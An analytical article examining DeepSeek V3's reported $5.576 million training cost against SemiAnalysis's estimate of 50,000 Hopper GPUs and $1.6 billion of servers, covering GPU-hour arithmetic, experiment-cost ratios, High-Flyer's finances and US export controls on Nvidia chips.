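# SemiAnalysis and Other Estimates of DeepSeek's True Compute and Spending

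## What did the $5.6 million figure count, and what did it leave out?

DeepSeek is an AI company based in Hangzhou, China. High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund founded by Liang Wenfeng, spun it off in May 2023 and funded its early work. On 26 December 2024, DeepSeek released V3, a large language model that anyone can download, with a technical report that put its training cost at $5.576 million. American labs were then citing costs of $100 million or more. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI infrastructure research and consulting firm led by Dylan Patel, published the best-known reply on 31 January 2025. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper GPUs and had about $1.6 billion of servers.

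The second number is nearly 300 times the first, but both could be right, because the first is what renting the hardware for a single training run would have cost, while the second is the purchase price of a whole stock of machines.

A GPU is a graphics processor, the chip that does most AI computation, and a GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour. Hopper is a generation of Nvidia chips, and the H100 is its standard model. Nvidia also made two versions for China under US export rules, the H800 and the H20. According to heise's *DeepSeek*, the H800 has slower links between chips, while the H20 has far less computing power but full-speed links and a lot of memory. The A100 belongs to the generation before Hopper. To describe a mix of these chips with one number, analysts convert it into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which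 compute as fast as H100s.

### The arithmetic

V3 has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and uses 37 billion of them for any one token (a word or piece of a word). DeepSeek trained it in three stages. Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million GPU-hours. Lengthening the stretch of text the model can handle at once took another 119,000, and post-training, which turns a text predictor into a usable assistant, took 5,000. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) prices the lot at an assumed rent of $2 an hour:

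2,664,000 + 119,000 + 5,000 = 2,788,000 GPU-hours

2,788,000 × $2 = $5,576,000

DeepSeek ran the job on 2,048 H800s. Dividing the hours by the chips gives 1,361 hours, or about 57 days.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, checked the reported GPU hours by estimating how much computation V3's training required. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so V3 needed about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about 23% of what DeepSeek's cluster could have done in the reported time at the H800's peak speed for 8-bit numbers, which is an unremarkable rate. If anything, the reported hours are high for a model of this design, and Epoch AI found no evidence of underreporting. The check relies on DeepSeek's reported token count, though anyone who downloads the model can verify the parameter count.

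In the same paragraph as the $5.576 million figure, DeepSeek wrote that the figure covers only the official training and excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a model or its data to see what difference that part makes. The official training is the final training run, which produced the released model.

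### How one run became the price of a model

Nvidia lost about half a trillion dollars of market value on 27 January 2025. Lyons (2025) writes in *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3* that the cost table in the V3 report played a key role in the panic. Investors compared it with Sam Altman's remark that OpenAI's GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, and with a similar remark by Anthropic's Dario Amodei about the models of the day. Neither man had explained what his figure covered. It might have been only a final run, since 30,000 GPUs at $3 an hour for 50 days cost $108 million, but it could equally have included failed runs, data and salaries. Lyons points out that a chief executive raising capital gains from quoting a large cost, while a self-funded Chinese laboratory short of chips gains from quoting a small one.

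Others repeated the cost comparison without the caveat about what the figure excluded. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), for instance, puts V3 at one-fiftieth of the cost of comparable models.

The timing of R1's release caused a second confusion. DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, on 20 January 2025, a week before the crash. The R1 paper gave no training cost, so people used the V3 figure instead. TweakTown's *DeepSeek misled the AI market* wrongly attributed the $5 million to R1, then mistook SemiAnalysis's estimate of company-wide hardware spending for the true cost of training the model.

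### The missing items

Sceptics listed various costs that the $5.6 million figure left out. *How DeepSeek Did It*, a news article on DeepSeek's methods, mentions salaries, data acquisition and annotation, failed training runs and other research. Patel and colleagues add the cost of owning the hardware, and compare the $6 million headline to quoting one line of a bill of materials as the price of the product. DeepSeek had disclosed only some of these omissions.

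The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report mentions the experiments left out of the figure but does not quantify them. They were probably substantial. According to Patel and colleagues, a team took several months to develop multi-head latent attention, a memory-saving technique that DeepSeek introduced with its previous model, V2.

It is less clear whether the figure includes failed runs. DeepSeek reported that V3's training never suffered an unrecoverable fault and never had to return to an earlier saved state, so the final run included no abandoned attempts. The caveat does not mention earlier failures, though "prior research" is broad enough to include them.

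The caveat covers experiments on data but does not mention collecting, cleaning or labelling the text. DeepSeek also trained V3 partly on the output of a model from its R1 series, a technique known as distillation. It disclosed this, but the cost table has no line for building the R1-series model.

DeepSeek's caveat does not mention salaries, though a careful reader could infer that the figure excludes them because the table consists entirely of GPU rent. The exclusion matters because research staff account for 29–49% of the cost of developing a frontier model, according to an Epoch AI breakdown that Lyons cites.

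R1's own training could hardly have been in a December report on V3. DeepSeek published no cost for it until September 2025.

DeepSeek said plainly that the rate of $2 an hour was an assumption. It did not say what it had paid for the machines in its cluster, and critics quickly added the cost of that purchase to the total.

### Why rent and purchase do not simply add up

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on lasting equipment, here mainly servers. Total cost of ownership is the purchase price plus the cost of running the equipment over its working life. A firm that rents out GPUs has to recover this total from its customers, along with a profit, so its hourly rental price includes part of the purchase price.

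By a rough calculation, about $2.4 million of V3's $5.576 million already pays for chips. This assumes a price of $30,000 for an H100, common in the market at the time, and a working life of four years, the period over which *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) spreads the environmental impact of making a GPU. A chip in constant use runs for about 35,000 hours in four years, so its price comes to roughly 86 cents an hour. Idle time or a shorter life would raise the chips' share.

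Buying 2,048 such chips outright would cost about $61 million. Adding that to the $5.576 million counts the $2.4 million in hardware costs twice. The larger error is charging the whole purchase to V3, whose training occupied the cluster for only 57 days, about 4% of a four-year life. An estimate can either charge rent for the hours used or spread purchase and running costs over all the work the machines do, but it shouldn't combine the two methods.

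### Lambert's estimate of a year at DeepSeek

Soon after V3 came out, Nathan Lambert, a researcher on the OLMo language models at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), estimated the cost of running DeepSeek for a year in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*. He put it closer to $500 million than to $5.5 million, and at $1 billion or more if the company had operated in the United States.

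He said his assumptions were loose and that he knew little about business costs in China. Outside estimates of DeepSeek's GPU stock ranged from 20,000 to 50,000 A100-equivalents. He thought the GPUs in a large cluster would cost over $1 billion at $30,000 per H100, and that computing alone would cost DeepSeek at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year, whether it owned the chips or rented them. Electricity would add more than $10 million. The V3 report lists 139 technical authors, whose pay could easily exceed $10 million.

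A billion dollars of GPUs written off over four years is $250 million a year, and the minimum figures for power and pay bring that to only $270 million, some way short of the total. A billion dollars would also buy about 33,000 H100s, which provide more computing power than 50,000 A100s. The estimate isn't an independent check on SemiAnalysis, because the 50,000 figure came from SemiAnalysis's Dylan Patel. Lambert does show that a company's budget covers all its projects, so it can be many times the rental cost of one training run without either number being false.

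### How large could the experiments have been?

Lambert guessed that pre-training experiments for V3 used two to four times the computing power DeepSeek reported. No outsider has DeepSeek's logs, but two other laboratories have made theirs public.

Morrison and colleagues at Ai2 counted the GPU-hours behind Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The final runs took 1.49 million GPU-hours. Development, which included trial settings, failed runs, data-mixing tests and ablations, took 6.85 million, or 82% of the total. Development's share was lowest in pre-training, at 68.5%, and was above 91% in every stage of post-training. The count excludes another 4.9 million hours on a different type of chip, used to generate synthetic training data. Ai2's earlier, simpler models needed much less trial and error. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language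 Models* (2025) reports that their development used 459 megawatt-hours of electricity, compared with 913 for the final runs.

The other laboratory is Kyutai, which let outside researchers read the logs for Moshi, a model for spoken conversation. López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) found in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* that the total computing was about 6.5 times that of the final run for the fairly standard text model underneath, and about 40 times for the main speech model, which was novel. Debugging and failed runs made up almost 14% of the computing they itemized.

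In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used company accounts to compare disclosed or estimated research computing budgets with the likely cost of released models. Final runs made up 9.6% of the budget at OpenAI, and at two Chinese companies they made up 12.3% (Z.ai) and 22.6% (MiniMax). These estimates have wide margins, and one MiniMax video model could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million.

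Applied to V3's $5.576 million, the ratios give the following totals for final run and experiments together, all at $2 per GPU-hour.

| Basis | Total as a multiple of the final run | Implied total for V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ai2's earlier models, by energy (*Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*) | 1.5 | $8 million |
| Guess for V3's pre-training experiments (Interconnects) | 3–5 | $17–28 million |
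| Olmo 3, pre-training only (Morrison and colleagues) | 3.2 | $18 million |
| MiniMax (Denain and Wu) | 4.4 | $25 million |
| Olmo 3, all stages (Morrison and colleagues) | 5.6 | $31 million |
| Moshi's text model (López-Rauhut and colleagues) | 6.5 | $36 million |
| Z.ai (Denain and Wu) | 8.1 | $45 million |
| OpenAI (Denain and Wu) | 10.4 | $58 million |
| Moshi's main speech model (López-Rauhut and colleagues) | 40 | $223 million |

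V3's ratio probably falls somewhere in the middle. DeepSeek had already shown in V2 that the two main parts of the design worked, so a ratio as high as Moshi's speech model had seems unlikely. But DeepSeek also trained V3 in 8-bit precision at a scale nobody had published before and tried a new way of balancing work inside the model, so the 1.5 of Ai2's early models looks too low. A company that follows others may also need fewer experiments. Denain and Wu looked for that effect and found it at MiniMax but not at Z.ai. There is also no clear rule for how much of V2's research to count toward V3.

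The evidence doesn't allow a precise estimate, but a total of $15 million to $60 million fits most of it. Even applying the 40-fold ratio to the $5.6 million figure gives about $224 million, far below $1 billion. Leaving out experiments can make the headline figure several times too low as a development cost, but the missing experiments can't by themselves bring V3's cost to $1 billion.

### The price of R1

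DeepSeek first published a training cost for R1 in September 2025, in the supplementary material of a peer-reviewed *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). An updated version of the preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives the breakdown. DeepSeek began by training R1-Zero, a trial version that learned to reason by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and is rewarded for good ones. This took 512 H800s about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. Creating example answers for a later stage took 5,000 GPU-hours, and training R1 itself took 41,000. At the same rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the total of 147,000 GPU-hours costs $294,000.

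The $294,000 covers only the training that turned the V3 base model into R1. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported it as coming on top of about $6 million. Together the two runs cost about $5.9 million. The R1 table also leaves out preparatory experiments on A100s with a 30-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek mentions without giving hours, and the pay of the people who checked the example answers.

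The disclosed cost of R1's extra training was less than a third of Epoch AI's estimate of around $1 million, though Epoch had warned that it guessed the batch size. Patel and colleagues had interpreted DeepSeek's silence as deliberate, reasoning that an honest figure would reveal more GPUs than the company wanted to admit. If DeepSeek's table is accurate, R1's final training needed a quarter of the V3 cluster for less than two weeks. This doesn't show how many GPUs DeepSeek has in total, but it removes one reason to think the number is large.

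### Comparing one final run with another

A final-run figure can fairly be compared with other final-run figures. Meta reported 30.8 million GPU-hours for Llama 3 405B, the open model that V3 overtook, and that count excludes Meta's experiments just as DeepSeek's excludes its own. V3 took about an eleventh of the hours. Epoch AI makes a similar comparison with the smaller Llama 3 70B, which used about twice V3's computing power but scores well below it, and attributes the gap to V3's better algorithms.

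V3's cost advantage is smaller against closed models. Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train, which makes V3 several times cheaper, but nowhere near fifty times. Patel and colleagues also cite Claude 3.5 Sonnet, arguing that Anthropic would not have raised billions if it had needed only tens of millions.

Lambert accepts the final-run figure as a measure of efficiency but calls it "deceptive" as the cost of a model. A team that already had DeepSeek's data, code and settings would spend close to $5.6 million to make V3 again. DeepSeek published the finished model and a detailed report but not the training data or the full code, so a newcomer in 2025 would still have had to pay for much of the research needed to find what worked.

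## How did SemiAnalysis reach 50,000 GPUs and $1.6 billion?

SemiAnalysis counted the chips it believed DeepSeek could use, priced the servers needed to hold them and added the cost of running those servers. In a 31 January 2025 report, Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper GPUs, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and had ordered many more H20s. DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared these GPUs, kept them at several sites and used them for trading, research, training and inference (running a finished model to answer users).

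Patel and colleagues were "confident" that DeepSeek had invested more than $500 million in GPUs, but said only that they "believe" it had 50,000 Hoppers. They estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion and that operating them cost $944 million. Both estimates depend on the chip count, so they are at least as uncertain.

### The table of 60,000 chips

The cost table covers 60,000 chips because it includes the 10,000 A100s that High-Flyer bought in 2021. The other 50,000 are Hoppers, which heise lists as 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s.

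Nvidia rates the H100's peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic at 989 trillion operations a second, the A100's at 312 trillion and the H20's at 148 trillion. Those ratings give the following H100-equivalents.

| Chip | Number in the table | H100-equivalents | Public support for the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | 3,200 | Liang's own statement and a technical paper |
| H800 | 10,000 | 10,000 | DeepSeek disclosed 2,048 |
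| H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | None from DeepSeek |
| H20 | 30,000 | 4,500 | None from DeepSeek |
| Total | 60,000 | 27,700 | |

Half the chips in the table are H20s, but they supply only about a sixth of the total computing power. That share understates how useful they are for inference, where memory matters more. Patel and colleagues say the H20s made DeepSeek's inference more efficient. For training a large model, the 50,000 Hoppers are equivalent to about 24,500 H100s.

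How many H20s DeepSeek had received is also unclear. The 50,000 total includes about 30,000 H20s that DeepSeek could already access, but Patel and colleagues wrote specifically about its H20s only to say that it had orders for many more. If all 30,000 were still on order, the Hopper count would fall by 60%, but the Hoppers' total computing power for training would fall by less than a fifth.

### What outsiders can check

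The A100s are the best documented. Liang said the company owned a cluster of 10,000, according to Sherwood News' *The trillion-dollar mystery surrounding DeepSeek’s Nvidia GPUs* (2025). *DeepSeek Unmasked*, an April 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on China, cites a 2024 technical paper about the same cluster.

DeepSeek has disclosed about a fifth of the H800s, the 2,048 it used to train V3. It could easily have owned more, since companies rarely put all their machines on one job, but it has not published a total. Patel and colleagues also mention job advertisements in which DeepSeek boasted of access to tens of thousands of GPUs. Those advertisements are consistent with the table, but they would also be consistent with a much smaller fleet.

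The free part of the SemiAnalysis report gives no source for the H100s or the H20s. Patel and colleagues estimate that Nvidia had made more than a million H20s in nine months. The 30,000 H20s credited to DeepSeek would be about 3% of that, so there were enough for DeepSeek to buy that many, but this doesn't show that it did.

Patel and colleagues refer readers who want more detail to their Accelerator Model, a data product that SemiAnalysis sells. They also promise an explanation of how DeepSeek got such a large cluster, in a section on export controls that only subscribers can read. SemiAnalysis may well have good evidence, since tracking chip supply is its business. But without the paid material, outsiders can't verify the chip count used in the calculation, only the arithmetic.

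The $500 million floor depends on fewer of the GPU counts than the $1.6 billion estimate does. Across 60,000 chips, $1.6 billion comes to about $26,700 per GPU, including its share of the server. At that price, the 20,000 H800s and H100s alone would cost about $530 million. The floor would therefore hold even if DeepSeek had none of the H20s in the table, but not if it had none of the H100s either.

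### The missing column

SemiAnalysis's first published cost totals were too low because they left out one of the table's columns. Glenn Luk, a commentator on China's economy, found the error when he checked the table. With the column restored, he got $1.6 billion of servers and about $640 million a year for all the chips. For the Hoppers alone, he got $1.4 billion and $545 million a year. The A100s account for the difference, about $200 million of servers and $95 million a year.

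Early accounts of the report by Patel and colleagues give the lower total. OODA Loop, a news digest, reported server capex of about $1.3 billion. Deccan Herald's *How much did it cost to train DeepSeek?* (2025), published in India on the morning of 1 February, also gives $1.3 billion. By 2 February, Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* gave $1.6 billion, the figure now in SemiAnalysis's text. SemiAnalysis therefore changed the number within about two days of publishing it.

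The $300 million increase is roughly what servers for 10,000 Hoppers would cost at the table's prices, which fits Luk's explanation. SemiAnalysis may have made the change because of him, or it may have found the mistake itself.

The correction from $1.3 billion to $1.6 billion added the price of chips that were already in the table, so the estimate of DeepSeek's fleet stayed the same. Articles from the first day still give the lower figure, which readers could easily mistake for a separate estimate.

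### From $1.6 billion to an annual cost

Patel and colleagues don't say in the free text what period the $944 million covers. According to heise, the costs leave out the development teams' salaries. They don't include separate computing time for experiments either, because DeepSeek ran those on the servers that the $1.6 billion had already paid for. The Monexus (2026) was therefore wrong to describe the $944 million as mostly research salaries and computing time for experiments. It also took the figure as an annual cost and put DeepSeek's true spending "comfortably above $2 billion".

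The period is almost certainly four years, the working life over which the table's costs run. Adding the purchase price to the operating cost and dividing by four gives

$1,600 million + $944 million = $2,544 million

$2,544 million ÷ 4 = $636 million a year

which is Luk's figure of about $640 million, allowing for rounding. An annual bill of $944 million would also be implausible on its own terms. It would come to about $15,700 a year for each of the 60,000 GPUs, more than half the price of the GPU and its share of the server. An H100 server with eight GPUs draws about 10 kilowatts at most, so at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour the electricity for each GPU costs around $1,100 a year. Spread over four years, the $944 million is about $3,900 per GPU per year, which leaves a reasonable amount for buildings, cooling and maintenance.

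The $636 million is an annual average, and High-Flyer and DeepSeek may not have spent that much in any one year. The purchases began in 2021, two years before DeepSeek existed, and the A100s, if depreciated over four years, were nearly written off by the time SemiAnalysis published its report. The H20s arrived much later, and some may never have arrived. In the average, the cost of every machine is also counted as DeepSeek's, including those that High-Flyer used for trading. Patel and colleagues give no split between the two companies.

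Staff pay would add to the total, but probably not enough to change its scale. Patel and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek has about 150 staff and mention alleged offers of more than $1.3 million to promising candidates. Even if all 150 earned $1.3 million a year, which is very unlikely, the payroll would be $195 million, less than a third of the annual cost of the hardware.

### How much of the fleet did V3 use?

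V3's training took 2.788 million GPU-hours. The table's 20,000 H800s and H100s, the chips best suited to training a model of that size, could supply far more in a year:

20,000 × 8,760 hours = 175.2 million GPU-hours

2.788 million ÷ 175.2 million = 1.6%

Those chips could have completed about 63 V3 training runs in a year, so attributing the price of the whole fleet to V3 overstates its cost.

SemiAnalysis's own costs can also be used to price the V3 run. Charging 1.6% of the $636 million to V3 gives about $10 million, which is too high because the $636 million also covers the A100s and H20s. Luk's figure for the Hoppers is $545 million a year. Fifty thousand chips supply 438 million GPU-hours in a year, so each hour costs about $1.24 and V3 would cost about $3.5 million. That is probably too low, because the average includes H20s, which cost less than H800s. Both calculations assume that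 the chips are never idle, and idle time would raise both results.

DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million for the cost of the final training run lies between the two, so SemiAnalysis's figures, taken at face value, are consistent with it.

Many headlines presented the cost of the fleet as the cost of training. Deccan Herald put the cost of training DeepSeek at "$1.3 bn, not $6 mn", and described much of that capital expenditure as money for operating and maintaining the clusters, which is a separate cost. Zuhair wrote in *AI Markets Were Deceived To Believe In DeepSeek’s Low Training Costs* that training had cost 400 times the reported amount. That ratio appears to come from adding the $1.6 billion to the $944 million and dividing by $6 million, so it compares the cost of a whole fleet over four years with the cost of using 2,048 chips for less than two months. A reader commenting under the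 Tom's Hardware article pointed out that the GPUs can still be used after the model is built.

The size of DeepSeek's GPU fleet still matters to anyone who hopes to repeat what the company did. In a post, Gavin Baker, an investor at the hedge fund Atreides Management, argued that a $6 million run can produce a model of this quality if the laboratory has already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research and has access to much larger clusters (quoted in McKenna, 2025, *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*).

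### Who else said 50,000?

Several prominent people and a congressional committee gave similar chip counts, which made SemiAnalysis's estimate look better supported than it was. In November 2024, a month before V3 came out, Patel wrote on X that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 Hopper GPUs. The table in the January report broke down the total he had already given.

Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data-labelling company Scale AI, told CNBC in January 2025 that his "understanding" was that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s but could not discuss them because of US export controls. He gave no source. Elon Musk replied "Obviously" to a clip of the interview, and news reports then quoted the two men together, though Musk had added no information. On 29 January, Sherwood News described most of the suspicion about DeepSeek's chips as speculation and found no evidence that the company had obtained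 smuggled H100s.

Heise suggests that Wang simply heard "Hopper" and took it to mean the H100, though he may have had his own information. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made that mistake. In a footnote to his late January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he admits to having said "50,000 H100's" in interviews and corrects this to a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s. Two chief executives gave the same number with the same wrong chip, so a shared origin is likely, though not proven.

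Amodei was more careful than Wang about where the number came from. He credited SemiAnalysis with the breakdown and wrote that "we can't be certain it is true". His estimate that the chips cost around $1 billion, or $20,000 each, uses SemiAnalysis's count, so it isn't evidence for that count. It is lower than Luk's $1.4 billion, perhaps because Amodei priced only the chips and Luk priced whole servers.

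Amodei used the 50,000 figure to argue that DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from that of American laboratories, with a fleet perhaps a third to half the size of theirs. He added that the mix of chips "doesn't change the situation much", but it matters a good deal for training. Colossus, the cluster of Musk's company xAI, had 100,000 H100s. DeepSeek's supposed 50,000 Hoppers would have been half as many chips but had only about a quarter of the computing power. Amodei ran a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for tighter export controls. Still, he clearly distinguished a company's total spending from its spending on one model, and he accepted the $6 million figure for V3 while noting that outsiders could not verify all of it.

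The House committee's report adds no evidence for the count, though it is the most official source to repeat it. The report gives the same four chip numbers as the SemiAnalysis table and cites only SemiAnalysis for them. The committee did its own research, meeting American AI companies and collecting Chinese corporate filings, but used it for other findings, such as DeepSeek's ownership and its alleged copying of American models.

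The claim grew stronger as the committee repeated it. Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek had "access to around 50,000 Hopper GPUs", which it shared with another company. The committee's report included the A100s and gave the total as "at least 60,000 Nvidia chips". The House Select Committee on China's press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), changed the claim from access to use, describing DeepSeek as "reportedly developed using over 60,000 Nvidia chips".

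The House Select Committee on China (2026) later obtained internal Nvidia documents and quoted one in a January 2026 letter to the US Commerce Secretary. According to that record, V3 needed only 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours for its full training. The wording matches the abstract of DeepSeek's V3 report, so Nvidia's staff probably copied it rather than measuring anything. The letter contains no count of DeepSeek's chips.

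## Could High-Flyer have paid for and obtained that many GPUs?

SemiAnalysis's estimate of 60,000 chips and $1.6 billion of servers can be right only if High-Flyer could raise that much money by early 2025 and find sellers despite US export rules. The public evidence on both points is better than the evidence for the chip count.

### From one card to 10,000

High-Flyer built up its stock of GPUs over many years. In Yu's *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), an interview from the month High-Flyer announced DeepSeek, Liang said the firm went from a single card to 100 in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and then 10,000. Yu reports that Firefly I, a 2019 supercomputer with 1,100 GPUs, cost about 200 million yuan, and that Firefly II, which followed two years later with about 10,000 A100s, cost 1 billion yuan (about $155 million at the time).

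DeepSeek later described Firefly II in a technical paper, *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), as having about 1,250 servers with eight A100s each. High-Flyer saved money by using A100s that plug into an ordinary server slot instead of Nvidia's ready-made DGX machines, in which fast links connect all the GPUs. Each server ran at about 83% of a DGX's speed for 60% of the price, and a simpler network helped bring the cost of the whole cluster down to about half that of a DGX cluster. The paper gives only relative prices, so it doesn't confirm the billion-yuan figure. The savings may explain why that figure is below the roughly $200 million in SemiAnalysis's table for the same chips.

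Liang also told Yu that electricity and maintenance cost only about 1% of the hardware's price each year. That looks a little low, because the cluster draws just over 3 megawatts, which at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $2.6 million a year, or 1.7% of $155 million. SemiAnalysis's $944 million of operating costs, spread over four years, is about 15% of the purchase price per year. Buildings and operations staff may explain some of the difference between its figure and Liang's. If High-Flyer ran its later machines as cheaply as Liang said, it needed money mostly to buy them.

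SemiAnalysis inferred all the chips in its estimate except the A100s and V3's 2,048 H800s. Gregory Allen, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told a House committee in April 2025 that SemiAnalysis had cited anonymous industry sources for its total (Allen's *DeepSeek: A Deep Dive*). In August 2024, An and colleagues outlined a network for DeepSeek's next generation of machines that could connect up to 32,768 GPUs, but the design doesn't prove that anyone bought the chips.

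### Luk's budget

Glenn Luk, who found the missing column in SemiAnalysis's first totals, also doubted that High-Flyer could afford such a fleet. He reasoned that a fund managing $7–8 billion earns about $70 million a year in management fees, which clients pay regardless of results. High-Flyer's returns had been weak since 2021. Luk concluded that it could have reinvested perhaps $400 million over its life. That would pay for the A100s and a 2,048-GPU cluster, which he priced at about $70 million, but it is only a quarter of $1.6 billion.

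Luk's price for the cluster works out to about $34,000 per H800, including each GPU's share of the server cost. The table below uses the same price for the H100s and a total of $155 million for the A100s.

| Fleet | Approximate cost | Multiple of Luk's $400 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 A100s and 2,048 H800s | $225 million | 0.6 |
| 10,000 A100s and 10,000 H800s | $500 million | 1.2 |
| The same plus 10,000 H100s | $840 million | 2.1 |
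| The same plus 30,000 H20s (SemiAnalysis's total) | $1.6 billion | 4 |

Luk's argument gives good reason to doubt the full $1.6 billion estimate, but it is weak against the claim of 10,000 H800s, which High-Flyer could have bought if his estimate of its budget was a quarter too low. It is equally weak against SemiAnalysis's more confident claim that DeepSeek had invested more than $500 million in GPUs.

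Luk's budget could easily be a quarter too low. According to Yu, High-Flyer managed over 100 billion yuan in 2021, about twice the amount Luk used. At the same rate, its management fees that year would have been about $145 million.

### Where else could the money have come from?

Hedge funds also take a share of their clients' profits, commonly 20%. DoNews' *DeepSeek Raises 50 Billion Yuan* (2026) gives High-Flyer's average return as 56.55% for 2025 and 85.15% over three years. If the second figure is cumulative, as it almost certainly is, the funds gained only about 18% in 2023 and 2024 together:

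1.8515 ÷ 1.5655 = 1.183

A 20% share of an 18% gain on $7.5 billion is about $270 million. Taxes and bonuses would reduce that, and clients who were still recovering earlier losses might have owed no fee. Even if Luk's $400 million included none of these fees, adding all of them would bring the total to $670 million. High-Flyer could then have bought the A100s and about 15,000 H800s or H100s, but that is far less than the whole fleet.

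Huxiu's *DeepSeek Raises 50 Billion Yuan in Its First Round* (2026) puts High-Flyer's profit at about 5 billion yuan ($700 million) a year. High-Flyer could have earned that much in a year like 2025, but too late to pay for the GPUs in SemiAnalysis's January 2025 estimate.

Liang's own fortune is harder to rule out as a source of funds. DeepSeek took outside money for the first time in June 2026, in a round of about 50 billion yuan. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang put in around 20 billion yuan "out of his own pocket". That is nearly $3 billion, almost twice the price of the whole fleet SemiAnalysis estimated.

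Nobody has published the source of the money, so we can only estimate how much of it Liang had in 2024. One possibility is that 5 billion yuan came from High-Flyer's 2025 profit and the other 15 billion was in its funds throughout that year. Subtracting the 2025 return, the 15 billion would have been worth 9.6 billion yuan, or about $1.3 billion, at the end of 2024. The figure would be lower if he borrowed some of the money or gained some of it in 2026. With $1.3 billion, Liang could have afforded far more GPUs than Luk allowed for. But any money he still had in 2026 was money he had not spent on GPUs, so he would have needed another $1.6 billion to buy the fleet as well.

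Liang's remarks about money don't settle whether High-Flyer could have paid for that many GPUs. In 2023 he told Yu that High-Flyer had an adequate research budget and could, if necessary, redirect the hundreds of millions of yuan it gave to charity each year. He later said that DeepSeek was short of advanced chips, not money. But in May 2026 he told investors that DeepSeek had started without much money or many cards, according to a transcript in Tencent Technology's *4 Hours, 118 Answers*. Yao (2026) notes in *This 42-Page PDF Really Is Very Liang Wenfeng* that the recording behind the transcript isn't public, though an investor has confirmed its contents to a Chinese newspaper. High-Flyer already had 10,000 A100s when it founded DeepSeek, so Liang was probably being modest, or comparing DeepSeek with much larger companies.

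High-Flyer could also have borrowed. Liang called Nvidia's cards "hard currency" because old ones resell well, which would make them decent collateral for a loan. Still, 5% interest on the missing $1.2 billion would be $60 million a year, most of the management fees in Luk's estimate. The Chinese press gives no sign of such a loan. Yema Finance's *How Far Is DeepSeek from Making Money?* (2026) reports that High-Flyer's own operating income covered all of DeepSeek's research, computing and pay for nearly three years, but it cites no financial accounts.

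Renting would have required less cash up front. SemiAnalysis claimed only that DeepSeek had "access" to the Hoppers, and Kungfu Finance's *50 Billion* (2026) takes DeepSeek's recent advertisements for data-centre engineers as a sign that it may have relied on rented computing. That is hard to reconcile with Patel and colleagues, who write that DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres. Renting also becomes expensive over time, and An and colleagues estimate that about two years of cloud rent can equal the price of a dedicated cluster. At $2 an hour each, 20,000 H800s or H100s would cost $350 million a year. DeepSeek could have rented a large fleet for just a few months, in which case SemiAnalysis's chip count could be roughly right even though someone else had spent the $1.6 billion.

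The best answer to Luk may be that DeepSeek had not yet paid for the H20s, which account for nearly half of the $1.6 billion. Nvidia had produced the chip in volume for only about nine months, so High-Flyer would have had to come up with some $760 million in roughly that time. If most of the H20s were still on order, the bill would fall towards $840 million. That is still twice Luk's budget, and it includes $340 million for H100s, which no Chinese company could lawfully buy.

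### Which chips could DeepSeek buy lawfully?

| Chip | When US rules allowed sales to China |
|---|---|
| A100 | Until October 2022 |
| H100 | Never |
| H800 | Until October 2023 |
| H20 | From its launch until April 2025, when the US began to require a licence |

High-Flyer's A100s predate the first export controls. Those controls, issued on 7 October 2022, restricted chips that exceeded thresholds for both computing power and the speed of the links between chips, including the A100 and the forthcoming H100. US officials expected Nvidia to need years to design a chip that fell below one of the thresholds. According to Allen, Nvidia instead blew fuses on finished A100s, which slowed the links without reducing computing power, and sold the result as the A800. Former officials told Allen that the government had understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not ban the A800 and the H800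 until October 2023. Patel and colleagues call this delay the key to DeepSeek's large cluster.

The lag can explain how High-Flyer obtained the H800s. Allen notes that Nvidia's disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the twelve months before the ban. At Luk's price, 10,000 H800s would be less than 4% of that, so there were plenty to buy. Paying for them in time was harder for High-Flyer, because a lawful purchase from Nvidia had to happen by October 2023, before most of the profit fees from 2023 and 2024 came in.

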